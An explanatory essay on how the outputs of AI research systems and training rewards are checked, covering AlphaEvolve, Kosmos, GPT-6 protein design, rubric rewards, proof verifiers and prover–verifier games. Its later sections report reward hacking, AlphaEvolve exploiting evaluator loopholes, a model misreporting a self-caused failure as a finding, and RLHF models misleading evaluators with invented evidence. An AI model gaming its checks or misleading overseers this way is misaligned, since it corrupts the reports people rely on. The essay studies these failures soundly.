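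Lean is a suitable format for mathematics, and some evaluation rules now require it, but a person still has to check each new formal statement. Software maintainers can refuse a patch that comes without a proof, but they rarely have a complete specification to prove the patch against. Nobody could enforce a rule like the SAT Competition's on a research report until somebody could specify what makes the report good.

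## Science: from scored programs to reports judged by experts

Some scientific questions have answers that a program can score, and Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work only on these. Google's AI co-scientist, Sakana AI's AI Scientist and Edison Scientific's Kosmos instead produce hypotheses, analyses and papers. Experts have to judge these outputs, because no program can decide whether a research report is good. Most of this work never had a mechanical checker, so outputs became less checkable mainly because people gave AI systems new tasks.

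### Search with a fixed scorer

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in December 2023, searches for programs. The user supplies an evaluator, which runs each candidate program and gives the result a score. The system then repeats a loop:

1. A language model reads a few of the best programs so far and writes a new one.
2. The evaluator runs the new program and scores what it produces.
3. The system discards programs that crash or break the rules, and stores the others with their scores.
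4. The next round starts from high-scoring programs. The system keeps several separate populations, so that one early success does not crowd out other ideas.

Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Three different points a, b and c lie on a line if a + b + c is a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because the third point on the line through any two of them has at least one coordinate equal to 2.

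Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. In eight dimensions the largest known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. To check it, a program goes through all the pairs of points, of which there are

512 × 511 ÷ 2 = 130,816

and confirms that the third point on each line is missing from the set. The language model had written only a function that gives every point a priority. Fixed code then added the points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line, so even a bad function produced a valid cap set, only a smaller one.

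AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It uses the same loop with stronger models and can change whole files of code instead of a single function. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which the mathematician Terence Tao co-wrote, says AlphaEvolve is meant for problems that involve constructing an object with good numerical properties, and stresses that it is not a general-purpose solver. HorizonMath, a later benchmark, collects open problems that a program can score.

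### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

Tao and three colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known construction in most cases and improved on it in several. Some of its programs produced a construction directly, while others were search methods, which the evaluator ran for a fixed time and scored by the best construction they found. AlphaEvolve often developed different search methods for different phases of the work.

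A score leaves some mathematical questions open. A cap set of 512 points proves that the maximum size is at least 512, but ruling out 513 would require a separate proof, as a SAT solver's answer of "unsatisfiable" does. Good constructions for a few sizes also don't prove that the pattern continues. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes people reviewing AlphaEvolve's outputs to verify the numerical scores and reconstruct missing arguments.

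Other AI systems can do some of that work. In one problem about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction over a finite number system, AlphaEvolve found a construction in the form of a scored program, Gemini Deep Think wrote a proof that it works in general, and AlphaProof formalized the proof in Lean.

The evaluator can be faulty. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* warns that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes, for example when an evaluator tested a condition at only some points. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the evaluator samples it at every multiple of 0.001. The function −sin²(1000πx) is zero at all those points and negative everywhere else, so it would pass. The researchers had to write stricter evaluators, using exact arithmetic where they could. A search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any such gap, so a stronger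 system needs a more careful evaluator.

### Hypotheses and manuscripts

Google's AI co-scientist, which the company announced in February 2025, takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns hypotheses with proposed experiments. It does not carry out the experiments. Several agents built on Gemini propose, criticise and revise ideas, and a tournament ranks them. In each match a model compares two hypotheses, and the winner gains points under the Elo system used in chess. If the ratings are R₁ and R₂, the first hypothesis should win with probability

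1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means that the model should prefer it about 91% of the time. The formula is exact, but what it predicts is the verdict of a model judge. Google found that answers with higher ratings were more often right on a set of difficult science questions. Those questions have an answer key, though, and new hypotheses do not.

Google therefore also turned to experts and laboratories. Specialists rated some of the hypotheses for novelty and likely impact. Others chose from existing drugs that the system suggested for a type of leukaemia, and some of their choices inhibited tumour cells in the laboratory. The most widely reported test used an unpublished result by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The co-scientist's top hypothesis matched their finding that these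 pieces of DNA acquire tails from different viruses. This is stronger evidence than a rating because the answer was fixed beforehand. But a 2023 paper by the same group had already reported that the DNA takes tails from viruses, so much of the answer was already available to the system.

The AI Scientist (2024), by the Tokyo company Sakana AI, covers more of the research process. It forms a hypothesis, writes and runs experiment code, and drafts a manuscript. The first version cost about $15 per paper. It works only on machine learning, where an experiment is a program. A model judge reviews each manuscript, and Sakana reported that this judge predicted a conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers.

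In 2025 Sakana tested a second version on human reviewers. With the organisers' agreement, it submitted three generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana itself thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference. Three papers are also too few to estimate a success rate, and reviewers usually don't rerun the experiments in the papers they judge.

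### Kosmos, statement by statement

The evidence on Kosmos is more detailed because its developers had experts check individual statements. Kosmos receives a dataset and a research goal, then works for up to 12 hours in cycles of data analysis and literature search. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. The run ends with three or four reports. Every statement in them cites either a paper or a notebook (a file that contains code and its results).

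The researchers took 102 statements from three reports. For each one, an expert tried to reproduce it with a separate analysis or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Basis of the statement | Statements | Supported by the expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
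| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation of results) | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least reliable on synthesis statements, which no program could have checked. There were only 19 of them, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but the experts' comments support this finding. They noted that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims. Mitchener and colleagues think it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

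One of the seven discoveries in the paper shows how a sound analysis can lead to an overconfident interpretation. Kosmos received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, some of which had been cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. It found that the building blocks of nucleotides had decreased while finished nucleotides had increased, and inferred that the cells were recycling old material. Its analysis closely matched one by humans that was unpublished at the time. For the 15 molecules that Kosmos ranked highest, the two sets of estimated changes were almost identical (R² = 0.998).

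Kosmos then ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making nucleotides from scratch, because nucleotide levels did not rise and fall with the levels of their raw materials. But the dataset recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, not how fast cells were producing it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusion is therefore not definitive. Rerunning the notebook would reproduce the correlations without revealing this problem.

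Two other discoveries also reproduced existing findings, so they could be checked against the human results. First Proof uses unpublished solutions for a similar reason. One of the three findings Kosmos reproduced was already public. Kosmos did not open the paper during the run, but the result may have been in its language models' training data. The four discoveries that Mitchener and colleagues describe as new had no earlier result to compare against, and domain experts checked them with further analyses.

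It is harder to measure how valuable a run is. Mitchener and colleagues first estimated how long a person would need for the same tasks, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 data analyses, at 174 working hours a month:

(1,500 × 0.25 + 166 × 2) ÷ 174 ≈ 4.1 months

This estimate counts everything Kosmos did, including analyses that a good scientist would have skipped. Seven academic groups that worked with Kosmos estimated how long its findings would have taken them, and their average was higher, at 6.1 months. Those estimates cover only the findings, but they came from collaborators who knew what Kosmos had produced.

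A user still has to work out which claims are worth keeping. According to Mitchener and colleagues, each run describes three or four discoveries with about 25 claims each, or 75 to 100 in total. At 79.4% accuracy, roughly 15 to 21 of them would be wrong. Every claim is traceable, but the researchers know of no automated method that reliably judges whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant.

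### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Kosmos dates from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The research group Epoch AI has tested more recent ones on tasks its employees do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Human graders, rather than a program, judge the work against written criteria and hold it to the standard they would apply to a colleague.

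In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues call this a fail because a person would still have to find and fix the mistakes, and because the models may have met the easier criteria. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement.

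In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The 22% figure was presumably correct, and an automatic comparison with the logs would have confirmed it. A program could also have flagged every run that hit the limit, but only if somebody had thought to check for that. Such checks are often easy to write once a person has noticed the mistake.

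The results in November were similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let a model grade its own reports.

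These are small tests by one organisation, and its graders may judge reports differently from other employers. Still, the results fit those for Kosmos a year earlier: models are now better at producing the numbers in a report than at deciding which of them matter.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October test. Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable one on the first try, so Epoch now partly automates that step. This did not require a mechanical checker, because a person can inspect a basic chart quickly. A research report takes much longer to read, and a mistake in it can be harder to see.

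### The laboratory as a checker

A laboratory can test some scientific outputs without anyone judging the reasoning behind them. If an AI system designs a protein to bind to a target, technicians can make the protein and measure whether it binds. This is slower and more expensive than running a test suite.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published results for proteins that its GPT-6 models had designed by reasoning and writing ordinary code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports evidence of binding to all five targets in its first experiment. A company called Onava tested 322 small proteins, and 35 of them bound, or 10.9%. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the hits:

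| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

More than half of the hits were for one target, so the average is a poor guide to results on a new one. The rate also depends on more than GPT-6.2, which designed the three-dimensional shapes. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. Stricter selection would probably have raised the rate without improving the designs.

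凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) compares the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for protein design. The two experiments shared only some of their targets, so the comparison is rough. GPT-6 did better at redesigning existing antibodies. Onava tested 182 new versions of the loops that six small antibodies use to grip a target, and 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) still bound. These rates are higher partly because the models started from antibodies that already worked.

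A low hit rate matters less here than it did for Aletheia's proofs. About one in nine designs bound, and laboratory tests could identify the ones that did without an expert reading 322 explanations. But each test takes materials and time, so researchers can't use these tests the way AlphaEvolve uses its evaluator, inside a search loop that tries many thousands of candidates.

Developers therefore also use computational tests, which are faster but less conclusive. On MotifBench, a benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, 43.7% of the designs by OpenAI's strongest internal model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. 凤凰网 notes that these results still need laboratory confirmation. OpenAI also acknowledged that the models might have memorized parts of some benchmarks, according to oaoage. Memorization is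 much less of a problem in laboratory tests of new designs.

### What binding does not show

Binding is only the first property a useful protein needs. As oaoage notes, later tests have to establish whether the protein is specific, stable, biologically active and safe. A protein that binds its target may still be useless as a drug if it also sticks to many other molecules. One that falls apart at body temperature may never reach the target.

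A protein can also bind its target without having any effect. Some tumours carry a surface protein, PD-L1, that suppresses immune cells by attaching to a partner on them. A designed protein that attached to a different part of PD-L1 might count as a hit without blocking that contact, so researchers have to measure what happens in cells. NVIDIA's *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* reports such a test for proteins that bind a receptor involved in muscle wasting. Some of them blocked the signal from myostatin, which restrains muscle growth. This result in cells does not show that the proteins would be safe or effective in a patient.

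Each later test of a drug measures something closer to what people want from it, and usually takes longer. Binding takes days or weeks to measure, while clinical trials can take years. Some kind of check therefore exists at every stage, but most of the early ones measure something easier to determine than whether the drug helps patients.

### Whether anyone gave up a checker

Developers kept using scorers for problems that had them, even after other systems had begun to produce reports. Sakana released the AI Scientist and Google announced the co-scientist before AlphaEvolve appeared, and Google built both AlphaEvolve and the co-scientist on Gemini models in much the same period. The dates therefore don't support an account in which systems advanced from scored programs to reports.

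Also, scientists had always judged hypotheses by reading them and then doing experiments, so the co-scientist and Kosmos did not replace an earlier system whose hypotheses a program could check.

The AI Scientist is closer to a change in output format. Machine-learning experiments often produce a score, such as a model's error on data it has not seen. AlphaEvolve would return a program with its score, while the AI Scientist returns a paper about the program. The paper adds claims that a program can't check, about why the method works and how it compares with earlier ones. But anyone with the code can still run it and obtain the score, so the experiment is as checkable as before.

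In protein design, GPT-6, a general language model, has taken over part of a specialised model's work. Its output is just as checkable, because a design is still a shape and a sequence that researchers can put through the same assay. GPT-6 also accepts instructions in ordinary language and can explain its approach, but researchers can test the protein without relying on that explanation.

### What a program can check in a report

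Even when nobody can specify what makes a report good, its authors can separate out some parts for a program to check:

| Part of the report | What a program can confirm | What an expert still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It runs on the stated data and produces the reported numbers | Whether the method suits the question |
| Data | The file is complete, unaltered and within the allowed ranges | Whether the measurements are sound and relevant |
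| Citations | The source exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the claim, and what other sources found |
| Conclusions | Very little, beyond agreement with the reported numbers | Whether they follow from the results and matter |

Searching for cited works can catch invented papers but not wrong attributions. One of the manuscripts Sakana submitted to the workshop credited a well-known type of neural network to a 2016 textbook instead of the researchers who introduced it in 1997. The textbook exists, so a search for the reference would have found nothing wrong.

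Rerunning the notebooks could have tested at most the 55 of Kosmos's 102 sampled statements that came from data analysis, and it probably would not have caught all eight of the wrong ones. A notebook that uses an unsuitable method gives the same result each time, whereas the experts did their own analyses and could disagree with the method.

Mitchener and colleagues did test some discoveries by repeating the analysis. One was Kosmos's claim that, in nerve cells affected by Alzheimer's disease, the average level of ten proteins falls as the disease progresses, and falls 3.47 times as fast beyond a certain point. They had the data-analysis agent test this claim five times on the same data, and all five runs supported it. A different statistical method put the turning point in nearly the same place. These results make a coding error unlikely. But the five runs used the same agent and dataset,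 and Kosmos had built the average from proteins that varied together in those data, so the runs' agreement is weaker evidence than a result from new patients would be.

New data gave a better test of another discovery. In ageing mice, Kosmos found that neurons in a brain region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease produce less of a group of proteins called flippases. These proteins keep a fat molecule on the inside of the cell's membrane. When the molecule appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to remove the neuron. Another laboratory's mouse data showed the same decline, though a smaller one, and human data from an early stage of the disease showed a comparable trend. A program could run that comparison if researchers stated in advance which genes should become less active, and by how much. Gene activity alone can't show that immune cells remove the neurons for this reason. To find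 out, researchers would have to restore the flippases in living tissue and see whether more neurons survive.

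## Training: from rewards computed by a checker to rewards given by a judge

Kosmos and other systems that write research reports run on language models, which developers train partly by rewarding good outputs. Training produces far too many outputs for people to grade them all. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check the output. For prose proofs, medical advice and research plans, developers increasingly use another model as a judge. This has extended training to work that no program can check, but it also rewards any output the judge approves by mistake.

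### Rewards from a checker

In reinforcement learning with a mechanical reward, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. A checker gives 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the others, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. A common method, GRPO, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one of four answers is right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Developers therefore look for problems that the model solves only some of the time.

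The best-known early example is the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for following the required format. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a box, where a program could compare it with the answer key. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, correct solutions in mathematics and code earned 1 and all others earned 0. Training with these rewards raised one version's score on AIME, an American contest with whole-number answers, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

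DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large training runs. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a later stage of training kept the rule-based rewards for reasoning and added learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

A model trained on mechanically computed rewards can still produce outputs that users cannot check mechanically. Lean's kernel, which supplied AlphaProof's rewards, can also check proofs of new theorems. But an answer key covers only the problems in it, so a user with a new problem has to judge both the model's final number and the text that comes with it.

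The answer key also checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models rewarded for correct final answers still often produce invalid proofs, and often approve faulty proofs when asked to check them. A problem that asks only for a proof has no final answer to compare with the key.

### Rubric rewards

A rubric divides the judgement of an open-ended answer into smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each question its own list of 7 to 20 criteria. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

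r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks how to treat a sprained ankle. With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use, a short rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to see a doctor | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends rest and raising the foot | Important | 0.7 | No |
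| Gives a usual recovery time | Optional | 0.3 | Yes |
| Avoids advising exercise through severe pain | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The reward is (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 2.9 ≈ 0.76. If the judge wrongly decides that the answer recommends rest, the reward rises to 1, and training no longer favours adding the missing advice.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a mechanical reward is the special case with one criterion, which a program checks. The formula is equally mechanical in both cases, and only the source of the values of c differs.

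Compared with training on a judge's overall mark from 1 to 10, their best method raised a small model's score on a medical benchmark by up to 31% in relative terms. In this method, the judge read the rubric and then chose a single mark instead of using the formula. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the marks in the main evaluation, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's preferences. An improvement of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions is better evidence that the model learned something, because those questions have an answer key.

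The quality of the rubric mattered too. On 1,000 medical questions, rubrics a model wrote with access to reference answers led to a score of 35.9%, about the same as physicians' rubrics (34.8%). When the model wrote rubrics without the reference answers, the score was 32.0%.

Developers also use rubrics alongside mechanical rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical arguments, which a reward for the final answer would not detect. It also reports that combining rule-based rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

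### Training a judge of proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, learned to write prose proofs from the verdicts of a trained judge. DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier model attempt them, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. The verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If the experts gave s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

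1 − |s′ − s|

Under this formula, a verifier could be rewarded for giving a flawed proof the correct score of 0 even if it justified the score with faults that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the listed faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The meta-verifier's average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

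The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward, provided it followed the required format, was

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment)

The accuracy of the self-assessment is again 1 − |s′ − s|, multiplied by the meta-verifier's mark. If that mark is 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Score the model gave itself | Reward |
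|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for bluffing. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, models had presented nearly all their wrong proofs as correct.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for experts to find, so DeepSeek automated the scoring. The verifier analysed each new proof many times. If enough analyses agreed on the lowest score given, and the meta-verifier confirmed the faults they listed, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof received a score of 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human scoring. In spot checks, the scores agreed well with experts' opinions, but by then models were producing the proofs,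 the rewards and the data for training the judge.

For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the most promising. It stopped after 16 rounds or when a proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts marked the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Those marks are much better evidence of the model's ability than Shao and colleagues' comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used problems and a verifier that Shao and colleagues had made themselves.

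### Unanimous judges at the 2026 olympiad

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method for NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra. It keeps the rewards for proofs but drops the one for self-assessment. In the paper's single-model experiments, the system makes up to 64 attempts to verify each proof. At least 60 must return a readable score, and all of those scores must be 1.

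The system they entered in the 2026 olympiad used a smaller panel. Two versions of the model, one fine-tuned on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning, each judged a proof eight times, and the proof was accepted only if it got full marks all 16 times. The system started with 384 attempts at each problem. If the panel accepted none of them, the system revised the best ones using the judges' criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

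The official graders marked every proof and gave the system 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for gold. The four proofs that the panel had accepted all received full marks. The searches on the other two problems were still running at the deadline, and the best available proofs earned one point each. The system's own scores had implied a total of about 32 points. A separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 reached about the same total, and both the system and the jury overrated the two proofs that earned one point.

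Moshkov and colleagues also compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from practice problems, counting a proof as correct if that jury gave it full marks:

| Judges | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
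| Both versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rule rejected four out of five correct proofs. That was acceptable in this search because a rejected proof could still be revised and submitted at the end, whereas accepting a wrong proof ended the search. The sample contained unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the percentages help compare the rules but do not predict error rates elsewhere.

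Repeated judging works well only if errors in the judgements are independent. If each of the 16 judgements independently had an even chance of missing a fault, all of them would miss it about once in 65,000 times. But one of the 25 proofs the panel accepted relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its answer. Each version had approved this proof all eight times, and so had the original Nemotron model when the researchers added it to the panel.

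### Outputs that persuade without being right

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated judgments reduces the noise in a judge's scores but not the bias. A small bias may matter little in a single evaluation, but training compares very many outputs and favours those that score highest. Training can therefore keep raising the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stagnates or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

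Human judges have biases too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this training on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an argument and ten to judge a program, which they could run, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

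| Task | Source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they aren't affected by changes in which questions it failed. Overall, the evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the model's accuracy barely increased.

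The trained models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though the evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier model's.

Wen and colleagues computed the reward for programs mechanically from the two simplest tests, which they chose to imitate how people check code. Training produced programs that passed simple tests without being correct. A reward based on true correctness produced better answers and misled people far less. This suggests that the weak rewards caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

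The models in this study had about seven billion parameters, and a specialist given a day would probably catch more errors than an evaluator given ten minutes. But reward and quality also diverged similarly in more recent experiments with rubric rewards.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong judge. At intervals, three frontier models applied the same rubrics to the answers. The researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit, and measured the share that all three frontier models rejected:

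| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of the later apparent progress was therefore false. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a criterion that the answer only partly met or assuming the answer made a claim that it never stated, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

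A better judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the frontier models compare the medical answers the model gave before and after training with the strong judge. The frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

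The likely explanation is how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer contains is much easier than listing every way a long one can mislead. Only models judged the comparison without rubrics, so some of their preference for the original model may come from a bias toward short answers. But the trained model's answers also contained more incorrect claims.

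### Making judges harder to exploit

One remedy is to stop training early, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. In an experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training judge's scores for the model's answers to medical questions kept rising, to 72%. Scores from a stronger judge, which cost 20 times as much to run, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and had fallen by step 600.

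Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to produce those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrowed as long as training taught the model the rubric's criteria. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing or began to widen at about the point where the frontier models' marks peaked.

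Yang and colleagues instead dropped a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion always earned a reward. On science questions, the stronger judge's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak when they dropped about half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they dropped none. The method was less effective when a rubric contained several versions of the same requirement. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%, and improved the results further.

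These methods leave the faults in the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing the rubrics before training begins. This approach could be combined with the other methods, since it works at a different stage.

### Prover–verifier training

A different approach rewards the model for solutions that a weaker judge can check reliably. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues tried this at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

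OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) begins with a model trained only to get the right answer. The model became accurate, but it started solving each problem in several ways at once, and its text eventually became largely unintelligible. The reward depended only on the answer, so nothing kept the explanation readable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

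The alternative used a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover received instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round had two stages:

1. The researchers trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. They trained the prover against that verifier. In the helpful role, it earned high rewards for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the sneaky role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that the verifier found convincing.

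The researchers then added the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that had worked on one verifier was less likely to work on the next. They wanted a verifier that would accept the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and reject every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to deceive it (soundness), but they could test only a few kinds of attack.

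OpenAI gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it multiplied correctly but used the wrong age for Aliya, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. A reader has to compare the solution with the question to notice this error.

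The helpful prover's solutions became easier for people to judge as training progressed, even though the verifier was a small model. By the end, they were about as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute worked well, while one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable. A verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to check.

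Training for checkability lowered accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". OpenAI reports that the method achieved half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60% with the method and 80% with training for correctness alone. The experiment covered only easy problems with known answers, so these figures don't reliably estimate the loss of accuracy on harder work.

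### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that accuracy fell partly because the same text had to serve as both working and explanation. They suggested training one model to solve problems and a second to turn its working into something people can check. Kim and Lee tested this idea with a solver trained only for correctness and a translator that had to keep the solver's answer. The translator had a helpful role and a sneaky one, and training in the helpful role discouraged it from making a wrong answer convincing.

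| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator preserved the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the accuracy. Its solutions also became shorter and more structured. But Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check them more easily, and the models were small and old by 2026 standards. The 22.3% is also probably larger than the usual loss of accuracy, because that prover could not reason before writing its solution, as Kim and Lee acknowledge.

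For its August 2026 results, OpenAI similarly divided the work between prose and Lean, but it used Lean's kernel, which is fixed, instead of a trained verifier.

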